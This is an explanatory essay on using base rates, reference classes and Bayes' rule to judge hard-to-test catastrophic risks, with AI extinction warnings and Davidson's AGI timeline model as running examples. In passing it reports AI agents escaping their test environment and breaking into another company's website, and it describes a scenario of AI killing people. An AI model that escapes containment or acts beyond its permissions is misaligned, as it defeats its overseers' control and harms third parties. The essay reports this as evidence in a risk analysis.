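# Using reference classes to judge claims about hard-to-test catastrophic risks

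## What base rates, the outside view and the inside view are

A base rate is the share of cases in a group that had a given outcome, such as the share of new restaurants that close within five years or of patients who recover from an operation. Forecasters use base rates to estimate the probability of an outcome in a new case before they study it closely, and psychologists have urged them to do so since the 1970s. This practice is easiest to defend when there are many similar past cases. People also use base rates to judge warnings of catastrophes that have never happened, but the value of doing so is disputed.

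In September 2026, for example, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at the AI companies OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims that AI could kill us all* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the post drew more than 150 million views in two days. Anthropic's head of alignment, who leads its work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, endorsed the post and put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade above 10 percent.

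One way to judge the warning is to examine the argument for it. According to Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* (2026), Coxon argues that the companies are racing toward self-improving superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and do not know how to control it. *Facing ai extinction* (2023) argues that human intelligence let people outcompete other species for resources, driving many extinct, and that AI could do the same to people. Other writers describe a sequence of events. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes with disbelief from "AI 2027", a scenario in which an AI that people think is safe covers the land with factories and then, in 2030, kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger who helped write "AI 2027", has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three.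 Judging the warning this way means asking whether each step is plausible and whether people could interrupt the sequence.

The other way is to look up how earlier warnings turned out, without examining the mechanism. Mueller (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, compares the same 10 percent figure with older alarms. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979, the political scientist Hans Morgenthau said that nothing could prevent a nuclear third world war. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, adds a magazine's 1964 announcement that the world had entered an age of famine. It treats AI as the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong.

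The two judgements rest on almost entirely different evidence. No fact about how AI systems are designed could weaken Mueller's list, and the analogy with other species would be just as good or bad if Morgenthau had been right.

### Why such a claim is hard to test

AI has never killed everyone, so nobody can count how often conditions like the present ones led to that result. Nobody can stage the event safely either, and the only observation that would prove the claim true would come too late to use. Researchers can test parts of the claim, and accidents sometimes provide evidence too. Forlini connects the reach of Coxon's post with the news that OpenAI's AI agents had escaped their test environment and broken into the website of another company, Hugging Face. That incident is evidence that AI systems can slip out of control, but much weaker evidence that a loss of control would kill everyone.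 Forlini also complained that Coxon produced no emails, screenshots or specific instances of negligence. Such documents could show that the companies behave recklessly, but they would not establish how large the danger is.

*Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) reviewed studies in which people gave a range that they were 98 percent sure contained some unknown quantity. The true value should have fallen outside the range 2 percent of the time, but it typically did so more than 25 percent of the time. Weather forecasters predicting the next day's temperature were an exception, and their stated probabilities closely matched the results. Kahneman and Tversky attributed this to repetition and to feedback after every forecast. Neither the people who predict human extinction nor the people who dismiss it have had that kind of practice.

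### Reference classes and the two views

A reference class is a set of past cases that a forecaster treats as similar enough to a new case to base a forecast on. A forecaster takes the outside view by relying on the record of those cases, and the inside view by reasoning about the causes and details of the new case. Kahneman and Tversky distinguished the two kinds of information involved. When a publisher predicts the sales of a new novel, the author, style and plot are "singular" information, and the sales figures of other novels are "distributional" information. They thought that people rely on singular information even when it is scanty and unreliable, and called the neglect of distributional information perhaps the major error of intuitive prediction.

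Some writers use "inside view" and "outside view" more loosely. According to the EA Forum's *Inside vs. outside view*, "outside view" can also mean an opinion that allows for other people's disagreement, or a third-person view of a problem. Neither meaning requires a record of past cases, and some writers would drop both terms because of the confusion.

The standard illustration comes from Kahneman's experience. In the 1970s he assembled a team in Israel to write a high-school curriculum and textbook on judgement and decision making. After about a year, when the team had finished an outline and a couple of chapters, he asked each member to write down privately how long it would take to submit a complete draft to the Ministry of Education. All the answers, including his own, were between 18 and 30 months.

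Kahneman then asked Seymour Fox, the team's expert on curriculum development, how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. In *Beware the ‘inside view’*, Kahneman recalls that Fox realised with some embarrassment that about 40 percent of them had never finished. Fox could think of none that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. When Kahneman asked how the present team compared, Fox replied that it was slightly below average. Minutes earlier, Fox had written down an estimate as hopeful as everyone else's, without connecting it to what he already knew about the other teams.

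The team carried on anyway. In the account Kahneman published with Dan Lovallo in 1993, quoted in *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote*, no one questioned whether Fox's figures were relevant; the group stopped discussing them. The book took eight more years, and nobody ever used it.

Kahneman says the team erred by extrapolating from the chapters it had already written, which were the easier ones, and by making no allowance for the divorces, illnesses and bureaucratic trouble that later delayed it. No one could have predicted any particular one of these, but the more hazards a project faces, the more likely it is that at least one will occur. With ten independent hazards that each have a 5 percent chance, the probability is about 40 percent. The same arithmetic lowers the probability of a detailed catastrophe scenario, because every step in it has to occur, although other routes may lead to the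 same outcome.

The story is weak evidence for the outside view. Fox gave his figures from memory, and Kahneman calls the method's accuracy here a fluke that should not count in its favour. He argues more generally that a well-chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies, and sometimes shows that the inside view is far from it.

### The procedure in three steps

Reference class forecasting turns the question put to Fox into a routine. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, who built on the work of Kahneman, Tversky and Lovallo, gives three steps:

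1. Identify a class of past, similar projects, broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a fair comparison.
2. Establish the distribution of outcomes in that class from reliable data.
3. Place the new project in the distribution to find its most likely outcome.

He applied them to British transport projects. For roads, the class consisted of 172 completed projects, and in 80 percent of them the cost exceeded the budget by 32 percent or less. Planners of a new motorway who accept a one-in-five risk of overspending should therefore add 32 percent to their own estimate, turning a £100 million budget into £132 million. If they accept an even chance of overspending, they need to add only 15 percent. They can make these adjustments without listing what might go wrong with this particular road.

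In the 1977 version the procedure had five steps, and the extra ones made room for the inside view. Kahneman and Tversky had the expert choose a class and estimate its distribution, and then also make an intuitive estimate of the case at hand, judge how predictable such outcomes are, and pull the estimate toward the class average accordingly:

corrected estimate = class average + r × (intuitive estimate − class average)

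Here r is the correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is 0 when the expert's impressions are worthless and 1 when they are perfect. In their example, an editor expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and books of its kind sell 4,000 on average. The editor can correctly pick which of two manuscripts will sell better 80 percent of the time, which corresponds to an r of roughly 0.6. The corrected estimate is 4,000 + 0.6 × (12,000 − 4,000), or 8,800 copies. The forecast should stay closer to the average when the subject is less predictable.

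Both versions have trouble predicting exceptional outcomes. Flyvbjerg grants that a forecast based on precedent may miss outcomes that lie outside all precedent. Kahneman and Tversky considered the objection that their correction would hardly ever predict an exceptional result. They answered that a fallible forecaster can catch a few exceptional cases only by wrongly predicting many others, which isn't worthwhile in most situations. It may well be worthwhile when the exceptional case is the death of everyone. This is a reason to take precautions at a low probability, but it does not make the probability any higher.

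The first step, choosing a reference class, also takes judgement. A book can be grouped with others by the same author, on the same topic or of the same general type, and the averages for these classes may differ. In a 2023 interview excerpted by Conversable Economist, Kahneman advised looking at several classes and thinking harder if they conflict.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

To combine a base rate with further evidence, forecasters use Bayes' rule, which is simplest when one works in odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4. The prior odds are the odds before one considers some piece of evidence, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The rule is:

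posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Evidence with a ratio above 1 makes the claim more probable, and evidence with a ratio below 1 makes it less probable. Evidence that is equally probable either way has a ratio of 1 and leaves the claim's probability unchanged, however striking it is.

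If one in twenty of a publisher's novels becomes a bestseller, the prior odds for a new manuscript are 1 to 19. Suppose a trusted reader loves the manuscript. In the past, this reader loved 60 percent of the manuscripts that became bestsellers and 12 percent of the rest, so the likelihood ratio is 60/12, or 5. The posterior odds are 5 to 19, a probability of about 21 percent. That is about four times the original chance, but the book still probably won't be a bestseller. Counting gives the same answer. Of 1,000 manuscripts, 50 become bestsellers, and the reader loves 30 of those and 114 of the other 950. So 30 of the 144 manuscripts the reader loves become bestsellers, which is about 21 percent.

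A base rate often serves as the prior, as it does here, but the two are distinct. Kahneman and Tversky point out that distributional information is defined by the kind of data it is, whereas a prior is whatever one believed before seeing the latest evidence. A prior may rest on theory or a hunch.

The rule also shows that survival is only weak evidence against a single catastrophe forecast. Mueller makes this point sarcastically when he remarks that if people are still here in ten years, those who gave a 10 percent chance of extinction will be free to announce that they were 90 percent right. If the risk over the decade really is 10 percent, the chance of surviving is 0.9; if the risk is negligible, the chance is close to 1. Survival therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 0.9, and someone who began at even odds between the two views should move only from 50 to 47 percent. A long series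 of such forecasts is more informative, which is why pooling many warnings into one class is attractive. If ten forecasts covered independent dangers and the 10 percent figures were right, the probability that all ten would pass without disaster would be 0.35. This leaves aside the complication that only survivors can do the counting.

### Events, predictions and people

One can ask how often a kind of disaster happens, how often warnings of it come true, or how often the people who give those warnings are right. Each question needs its own reference class, and the answers can be very different.

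Some rare events can be predicted reliably. A total solar eclipse reaches any given town only about once in several centuries, yet when astronomers announce one they are almost certain to be right. Warnings that are usually wrong can also be about a real danger. If an engineer warns every year that a dam will fail within twelve months, and it fails in its fiftieth year, 49 of the 50 warnings were wrong. Anyone who judged the danger only by the record of past warnings would have put it close to zero in the final year.

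In the textbook story, Fox supplied a class of events, which was other curriculum projects with their failures and completion times. A class of predictions would be authors' schedules compared with their actual delivery dates. Kahneman and Tversky observe that scientists and writers are notorious for underestimating how long their work will take. A class based on people would show how well these particular team members had estimated their earlier projects.

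Comparing predictions instead of events can provide a reference class for a forecast that seems to have none. Kahneman and Tversky noticed that development projects in different technologies are hard to compare by cost but easier to compare by percentage cost overrun, which measures the error in a forecast, because planners are unrealistic for much the same reasons everywhere. Mueller's comparison similarly relies on past predictions. No machine has ever exterminated humanity, but there have been plenty of warnings of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, toxic pollution, overpopulation and global warming before it discusses AI. The comparison is informative to the extent that whatever misled the earlier alarmists also affects the present ones. It must also include the warnings that came true, because a list of failed warnings alone doesn't give a base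 rate.

Forecasters' track records also need to be considered separately, since a careful forecaster and a careless one can issue the same warning. Flyvbjerg lets planners add less than the standard percentage only if they have evidence that they estimate costs significantly better than the colleagues whose projects make up the class. Forecasting tournaments collect this sort of evidence. Schoemaker and Tetlock (2016), in *Superforecasting*, describe one that ran from 2011 to 2015, in which more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions on matters such as whether Greece would leave the eurozone. It was held partly to find out whether some people are naturally better at prediction than others. Neither Coxon and the colleagues who agree with him nor anyone else has a comparable score on the extinction of species or the fall of civilisations. A critic who wants to judge them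 by a track record has to use other people's, perhaps that of AI researchers who forecast the progress of their field or of people who predicted the end of the world.

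## Why one event has many base rates

A case belongs to as many classes as it has properties, and those classes usually have different base rates. The English logician John Venn illustrated this in the nineteenth century with an imaginary patient, John Smith, who is English and has consumption (tuberculosis). Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten English people and benefits nine out of ten consumptives. Both figures can be correct, and both apply to Smith, so whether he should go depends on which class he counts himself in. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

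Venn thought the problem was less serious when the classes are nested. Smith, for example, is an animal, a mammal, a man and an Englishman, and nobody would estimate his lifespan from the mortality of animals in general. The narrower class is usually the better guide, until it contains hardly any cases.

Reichenbach, in *Philosophical Foundations of Probability*, treats every probability as a relation between two classes. In the statement that a die has a one-in-six chance of landing on six, the reference class consists of casts of the die, and the other class consists of casts that show a six. People often leave the reference class out, for instance when they speak of the probability that a certain person will die or that a government will fall. Two people can then give different probabilities for the same death and both be right about the class they have in mind. (In anthropic reasoning,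 which draws conclusions from one's own position among observers, "reference class" has a separate meaning: in Simpson (2016), in *Apocalypse Now?*, for example, it is a class of observers among whom one assumes oneself to be typical.)

### Whether one of the probabilities is the true one

Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, separates two questions. The metaphysical question is whether an event has a single true probability, regardless of how it is classified. The practical question, which Hájek calls epistemological, is which class a person should use. Even if Smith had one true chance of dying this year, he would still have to work out which mortality table gave the closest estimate.

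Many philosophers have regarded the problem as a defect of frequentism, which defines probability as the share of cases in a class. Hájek argues that the main rival theories have it too:

- The classical theory counts equally possible outcomes, and the count depends on how one divides up the possibilities.
- The logical theory measures how strongly evidence supports a claim, so the probability changes with the evidence one includes.
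- The propensity theory refers to the tendency of a physical set-up to produce an outcome, and someone has to decide which features belong to the set-up.
- The subjective theory identifies probability with a person's degree of belief. If it also requires beliefs to match known frequencies, the person must choose which frequencies to match.

A subjectivist can avoid this problem by dropping that requirement and accepting any degrees of belief that are consistent with one another. Hájek calls such positions "no-theory" theories because they leave unclear why anyone should use probabilities to make decisions.

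Hájek answers the metaphysical question by treating conditional probability as basic. Smith has one probability of dying given that he is English and another given that he is a 50-year-old Englishman with tuberculosis, and there need be no further fact about his unconditional probability of dying. He concedes that this leaves the practical question open. Reichenbach held a similar view of single events. He thought their probabilities were strictly a fiction, carried over from the class to the individual, but a useful one, because a person who always bets on the more probable outcome will win more often over many bets.

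### Similar cases or many cases

In practice, Reichenbach recommended using the "narrowest reference class for which we have reliable statistics". He thought a physician would know which class this was for a patient, but he considered the choice difficult for political events because the statistical laws of politics were not well known.

The rule involves a trade-off, which some invented numbers make visible. Suppose engineers want to know the chance that a new earth-fill dam in an earthquake zone will fail within 20 years of completion. They have records for three nested classes:

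| Class (invented counts) | Dams | Failures | Base rate | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All large dams | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | 0.8–1.2% |
| Earth-fill dams | 1,000 | 40 | 4% | 2.9–5.4% |
| Earth-fill dams in earthquake zones | 20 | 2 | 10% | 1.2–32% |

The last column gives the approximate range of underlying failure rates compatible with each count. The dams in the bottom row are most like the new one, but there are so few of them that one more failure would raise the rate from 10 to 15 percent. The estimate in the top row is precise, but most of the dams in it are of a different type and stand on steadier ground. The interval accounts only for chance variation in the number of failures, not for the difference between those dams and the new one. Records of more concrete dams would narrow the interval without reducing that difference.

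Reichenbach's rule doesn't determine which row to use, because he set no threshold for reliable statistics. An engineer who insists on at least a hundred cases will answer 4 percent, and one who accepts twenty will answer 10 percent. A narrower class also isn't always better. Restricting the class to dams whose names begin with M would throw away data for no gain, since a dam's name is unrelated to whether it fails.

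Roth and Tolbert (2025) point out in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale* that the narrowest possible class, people identical to a given person in every way, is empty. They also discuss a stricter standard from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, who wanted a class so uniform that dividing it further would not change the rate. A finite record can never establish that a class meets this standard, because there is always another way to divide it.

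### Overlaps and averages

The rule gives no answer when the classes overlap but neither contains the other, as in Smith's case. The natural response is to look at the overlap, here consumptive English people who moved to Madeira. If good records of this group exist, they should replace both of the other figures. Without such records, as Venn noted, the two original rates are compatible with nearly all of these people dying or nearly all of them recovering.

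Roth and Tolbert give a version of a legal puzzle about a rodeo. Only 10 of the 1,000 people in the crowd paid for admission. Nine of the ten boy scouts in the crowd paid, as did two of the three Canadians. Alfred is the only Canadian scout, so there are no others to compare him with. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 percent based on the whole crowd, 10 percent based on the scouts and 33 percent based on the Canadians.

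In this case, the counts show that Alfred paid. Nine scouts and two Canadians paid, which would make eleven people if nobody belonged to both groups. Only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a scout and a Canadian, and Alfred is the only person who is both. If eleven people had paid, the puzzle would be as hard as its inventor intended. Known totals always limit what can be true of an overlap, but they rarely determine it fully.

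In *A Formal Solution to Reichenbach's Reference Class Problem*, Thorn (2019) argues that when two classes conflict and their overlap has no record, one can often still make a reasonable inference about a class more specific than either, contrary to the common view that one can draw no conclusion. Such an inference would give a starting point for judging Smith's case, though a few dozen actual case histories from Madeira could easily overturn it.

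Averaging the rates is simpler, but the result depends on which classes someone thought to list. The three dam classes average 5 percent, but that average counts the twenty dams in the bottom row three times. Adding all civil engineering works, with an invented failure rate of 0.2 percent, would lower the average to 3.8 percent without any new evidence about dams.

Averaging base rates can also mislead because the right answer may lie outside the range of the rates being averaged. Suppose that 1 percent of all dams fail, but 4 percent of earth-fill dams and 4 percent of dams in earthquake zones do. For a dam with both features, averaging the last two rates gives 4 percent. But each feature multiplies the odds of failure by about 4.1. If the features occur independently, both among dams that fail and among those that stand, the odds for a dam with both rise from 1:99 to about 17:99, a probability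 of 15 percent. If both features matter for the same underlying reason, such as loose soil, the true figure may be close to 4 percent. The separate rates are not enough to determine which is the case.

### Model selection and partial pooling

Statisticians have methods that let the data decide how finely to divide a class. One is to treat each way of dividing the dams as a model and give each model a score. A common score is the Akaike information criterion:

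AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of separate failure rates in the model, and L is the probability of the whole observed record if those rates are correct. Lower scores are better. Dividing a class never makes the fit worse, so the first term adds two points for each additional rate. A division therefore lowers the score only if it improves the fit by more than two points.

With the invented counts, a model with a single rate for all dams scores 1,122.0. A model with one rate for earth-fill dams and another for the rest scores 1,060.8, and a model that also separates the twenty dams in earthquake zones scores 1,061.4. The two-rate model has the lowest score by a small margin, so the estimate for the new dam is 4 percent. If one more of those twenty dams had failed, the three-rate model would have scored lowest, and the estimate would have been 15 percent. Reporting only the chosen model's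 estimate hides how close the scores were. The criterion also compares only the models that somebody has proposed, and it measures how well they predict failures across all 10,000 dams, only a tiny fraction of which closely resemble the new one.

Partial pooling avoids the jump by drawing the rate of a small class toward the rate of a larger one:

estimate = (failures in small class + m × rate in larger class) / (cases in small class + m)

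The number m is how many cases the larger class's rate should count for. If m is 100, the estimate for the new dam is (2 + 4)/120, or 5 percent, and if m is 20, it is 7 percent. As the small class grows, its own record counts for more. With 200 failures among 2,000 dams and m still at 100, the estimate would be 9.7 percent. Kahneman and Tversky's correction for the editor's sales forecast likewise pulls an unreliable figure toward the class average.

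To find m, statisticians compare the failure rates of many small classes of the same kind, such as earth-fill dams in deserts, on clay or in the tropics. If these rates differ by little more than chance would produce, the larger class is a good guide and m should be high, but if they differ widely, m should be low. This works well with dozens of small classes, but with only one, m is a guess. The estimate also depends on which larger class they choose. Pooling toward the 1 percent rate for all dams, with m at 100, gives 2.5 percent instead of 5.

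### When past cases are a guide to the next

All these methods assume that, as far as anyone can tell, the new dam is no different from the others in its class. Statisticians call this exchangeability. Cases are exchangeable for a forecaster if the probability the forecaster gives to any pattern of outcomes depends only on how many failures it contains, not on which cases fail. Cards dealt from a well-shuffled pack are exchangeable, even though each card dealt changes the odds for the rest.

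Exchangeability allows an inference from old cases to a new one. Suppose the new dam is exchangeable with the 20 old ones in earthquake zones, and three of the 21 fail. No dam is more likely than any other to be one of the three, so the new dam's chance of failing is 3 in 21. Without exchangeability, the new dam could be certain to survive or certain to fail, even if three of the 21 still failed.

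Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, proves a related result about track records. Suppose a forecasting method's predictions are too high by an average of 20 percentage points across a population of cases. In a sample of 200 cases, its average error will be below 5 points at most about 10 percent of the time. In a sample of 500, the limit is 0.4 percent. A good record over hundreds of cases is therefore seldom a fluke. But in a sample of 20, the limit is 80 percent, so the result does little to rule out a fluke. The result applies only to new cases that one can regard as coming from the same population as the old ones.

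Exchangeability can fail when the new case differs from the old ones in something that causes the outcome. Suppose both dams that failed in earthquake zones had spillways too small for a flood, and the new dam has a large one. Because exchangeability depends partly on what the forecaster knows, an engineer who knows this can no longer treat the new dam as a random member of the group, but an insurer who knows nothing about spillways still can.

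Roth and Tolbert describe someone who ignored a fact in plain view. The historian John Hope Franklin, who was Black, belonged to a club in Washington where most attendants but few members were Black. A white woman handed him her coat check and told him to fetch her coat. All the attendants wore uniforms, and Franklin did not. She may have been right about how many Black people at the club were attendants, but that rate had no bearing on Franklin, whose clothes already showed that he wasn't one.

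Exchangeability also fails when the process that produces the outcomes changes over time. Suppose 300 of the 1,000 earth-fill dams were built before 1950 and 30 of these failed, while only 10 of the 700 later ones did. The overall failure rate is 4 percent, but the rate is 10 percent for the early dams and 1.4 percent for the later ones. If engineers are still learning from each failure, the rate for a dam completed now may be lower than any in the record.

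A forecast can also change the process it describes. Venn imagined an insurance office that publishes separate rates for English people and for consumptives who move to Madeira. English consumptives would soon notice that they got better terms by applying as consumptives, and once they did, the remaining English applicants would no longer match the group the office had used to calculate its rate. A warning of disaster can similarly change the process it describes if people act on it.

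Disputes about AI often concern these two failures. People who see advanced AI as a new kind of cause deny that it is exchangeable with earlier technologies, while critics such as Mueller argue that the warnings, at least, resemble earlier ones. Some writers call this kind of argument "reference class tennis" because each side can name a reference class that supports its view.

### Many predictions and a single one

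The problem is less serious for people who make thousands of predictions. Roth and Tolbert consider a hospital with two computer models that estimate each patient's risk of readmission. Both models match the observed rates in every class of patient that anyone has checked, but they disagree about many individuals. The hospital can group the patients to whom one model gives a distinctly higher risk than the other, treat them as a new reference class, and count how many are readmitted. Because the two models predict different rates for this group, at least one must be wrong, and the hospital can use the count to correct it.

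The hospital then repeats the process with the next group on which the models disagree. Each correction makes a model more accurate overall, so the process must eventually end. Roth and Tolbert estimate that bringing two fairly accurate models within 5 percentage points of each other for 95 percent of patients would take roughly 800 rounds and 34,000 patient records.

The method works because the hospital can count outcomes among the patients in dispute. Roth and Tolbert accept that the method cannot resolve a disagreement about a single prediction. If one person gives human extinction from AI a 1 percent chance and another gives it 30 percent, they disagree about one event, and there is no group of such events whose outcomes they could count.

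Höltgen goes further and argues that the reference class problem "is not actually a problem". On his account, every probability comes from a prediction method, whose user keeps some facts about the case, discards the rest and applies a rule that turns the remaining facts into a number. Choosing a reference class is one way of deciding which facts to keep, but it doesn't fix the number, because two mortality tables for the same class may differ. The actress Angelina Jolie reported that her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87 percent, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks there was no truer number for the doctors to discover, and that Jolie was right to treat 87 percent as her own risk as long as she understood that it depended on their method.

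If no number is the true one, methods must be judged by some other standard, and Höltgen uses calibration. Predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur in it. Different methods may be calibrated on different sets, so people should pick a method that can be expected to be calibrated on the set that matters to them.

An insurer can use base rates without asking which one is a dam's true probability of failure, because it knows which dams it will have to pay for. Giving each of the 10,000 dams a 1 percent chance of failure correctly predicts 100 failures. Giving the 1,000 earth-fill dams 4 percent and the others 0.67 percent also predicts 100. A company that insures all the dams for the same amount can use either method to set aside enough money. A company that insures only the earth-fill dams needs the second method, because the first would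 lead it to expect 10 failures when there will be 40.

People who live below the new dam are in a different position, because the set that matters to them has one member. The dam will either fail or stand, so no prediction strictly between 0 and 100 percent can be calibrated on it. The figures of 1, 4 and 10 percent are each calibrated on some larger set, and Höltgen's advice gives the residents no reason to prefer one of those sets to another. He acknowledges this difficulty and considers calibration too much to hope for with a few decisions that have grave consequences. He maintains that a method's good record still gives some reason, perhaps a small one, to trust it in a single case, and suggests that people may sensibly be more cautious when the stakes are this high. But the residents would still have to decide which record is relevant to their dam, which is the practical question Hájek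 left open.

One might instead judge a method by how well it does over many unrelated decisions. Reichenbach allowed for this when he wrote that the events in a long series of bets need not all be of the same kind, and Höltgen shows that predictions from several calibrated methods remain calibrated when taken together. A government that faces dozens of separate dangers could reasonably choose its methods this way, accepting that it will misjudge some of the dangers. The argument is weaker when one of the dangers is human extinction, because a government that underestimates it will have no later decisions to make up for the loss.

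## Estimating the chance of something that has never happened

When an outcome has never occurred, its base rate is zero in every class, but that doesn't mean its probability is zero. A new type of aircraft that has made seven flights without crashing can still crash. Seven safe flights are evidence against a crash rate of one in two, and eighty would be evidence against a rate of one in ten. There are simple formulas for what can be inferred from such a record, but each depends on choices that can't be determined from the record itself.

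### Zero events in n trials

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace assumed that every trial has the same unknown chance p of producing the outcome, and that all values of p from 0 to 1 are equally likely before the first trial. His rule can be derived without calculus. Throw a marker at random onto a line of length 1, and let p be its distance from the left end. Each trial is another random throw, and the outcome occurs if it lands to the left of the marker. After n trials, s of which produced the outcome, the line holds n + 1 points, counting the marker, and these divide it into n + 2 gaps. For someone who knows only the order of the points, the next throw is equally likely to land in any gap, and s + 1 of the gaps are to the left of the marker. The chance that the next trial produces the outcome is therefore:

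(s + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace's rule works as if the forecaster had already seen two imaginary trials, one with the outcome and one without. The statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a prior that amounts to half a trial of each kind, which gives:

(s + 0.5) / (n + 1)

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, which suits events that are almost certain to happen or almost certain not to.

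Calculating an upper bound does not require a prior. If each trial has a chance p of producing the outcome, the probability of n trials without it is (1 − p)^n. This equals 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large. If p were any higher, the chance of n trials without the outcome would be below 5 percent.

| Zero events in | 7 trials | 80 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Laplace's rule | 11.1% | 1.2% |
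| Jeffreys version | 6.3% | 0.6% |
| 95 percent upper bound | 34.8% | 3.7% |
| Shortcut, 3/n | 42.9% | 3.8% |

The estimate changes by a factor of about two with the choice of prior and by a factor of nine or ten with the number of trials, which often depends on how a trial is defined. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff applied the Jeffreys version to past inventions that might have seemed to threaten extinction, and got 0.6 percent when the definition included about 80 inventions and 6.3 percent when it included about 7.

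A record with no occurrences also does little to distinguish low rates from very low ones. The chance of seeing no occurrences in 80 trials is 45 percent if the true rate is 1 percent, and 99 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. The likelihood ratio is only about 2, so someone who had good reasons to believe either rate beforehand should still mostly believe it afterwards.

### Davidson's forecast of human-level AI

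*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, is an elaborate attempt to improve on Laplace's rule. Davidson set out to estimate the probability that someone would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2036. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagined a person who had gone into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and had since heard only how much effort went into the field and that it had not yet produced AGI.

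Under Laplace's rule, the chance of at least one success in the next m trials, after n failures, is m/(n + m + 1). With 64 years of failure and 16 years to go, that is 16/81, or 20 percent. Davidson rejected this figure because the same rule would have given AGI a 50 percent chance in the first year of research and a 91 percent chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the unit of time, falling to 83 percent if a trial lasts two years and rising to 99 percent if it lasts a month. (The unit hardly matters after a long record: monthly trials still give 20 percent by 2036.)

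His remedy was to choose the chance of success on the first trial, instead of letting Laplace's assumption fix it at one half. If the first-trial probability is 1/N, and the prior still contains one imaginary success, the formula becomes:

chance of success in the next m trials = m / (N − 1 + n + m)

Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2. Davidson's central choice was 300, which gives 16/379, or 4.2 percent by 2036. A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a summary of the model, objected that it isn't clear what counts as a "first trial" of AI research. A first-trial probability of 1/300 can instead be interpreted as an even chance of success within 299 years, which avoids this problem.

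Davidson set the figure by comparing AGI with four classes:

| Class | Implied first-trial probability (per year) | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; estimates of 1/300 and 1/50 | Most informative |
| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
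| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

The evidence for the top row was a list of 11 scientific and technological successes that took a median of 75 years. Davidson lowered one of his estimates because the list leaves out failures. He considered all four arguments fairly weak and settled on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, which gives a 1.5 to 9 percent chance by 2036.

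The 64 years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1/300 to 1/364, because a person who expected the work to take centuries learns little from a few decades of failure. Davidson concluded that anyone who put the chance of AGI by 2036 much below 5 percent must have thought from the start that AGI was extremely difficult.

Davidson also had to decide what counts as a trial. Counting every year since 5000 BC, on the argument that people have been trying to automate their work since then, lowers the estimate to 0.2 percent. Davidson thought a year in the ancient world should count for much less than a modern one. When he weighted each year by its technological progress, the seven millennia before 1956 counted as only 139 modern years, and the estimate was 3.1 percent. Measuring trials by research effort raises the estimate, because effort was growing fast and many more trials would take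 place before 2036. His central estimate was 8 percent when he counted the work of researchers and 15 percent when he counted computing power. He gave these two measures and calendar time equal weight, reserved a tenth of the weight for the possibility that AGI can never be built, and arrived at about 8 percent. Other inputs that he found plausible gave estimates from 1 to 18 percent.

It is too early to score the forecast, but later forecasters with more evidence have mostly expected AGI sooner. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) predicted that an AI system able to replace a company's entire human research staff would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. But in June, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) gave a median date of 2050 for AGI, using a somewhat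 different definition, according to *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026).

Davidson's method could not have used the evidence behind these forecasts, because it excluded any information about how close AI was to AGI. He had listed this as a weakness, but he expected it to make the near-term estimates too high, since the systems of the time fell so far short of AGI. Six more years without AGI would have lowered the calendar-year estimate for 2036 from 4.2 to 2.6 percent. Meanwhile, AI systems were improving faster than most people expected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and AI experts had both been too cautious.

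### A base rate that went out of date

Of Davidson's four classes, mathematical conjectures had the best data. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how the research group AI Impacts collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia and recorded when mathematicians proposed and settled them. The group counted open conjectures as having lasted at least until the present, because leaving them out would have made conjectures look easier to settle than they are. The results fitted a curve on which half of all conjectures remain open after 117 years. This corresponds to a chance of about 0.6 percent a year, or 1 in 170, that an open conjecture will be settled, however long it has been open. Bergal warned that people may be more likely to remember old conjectures that someone solved, and that especially hard problems may be more famous.

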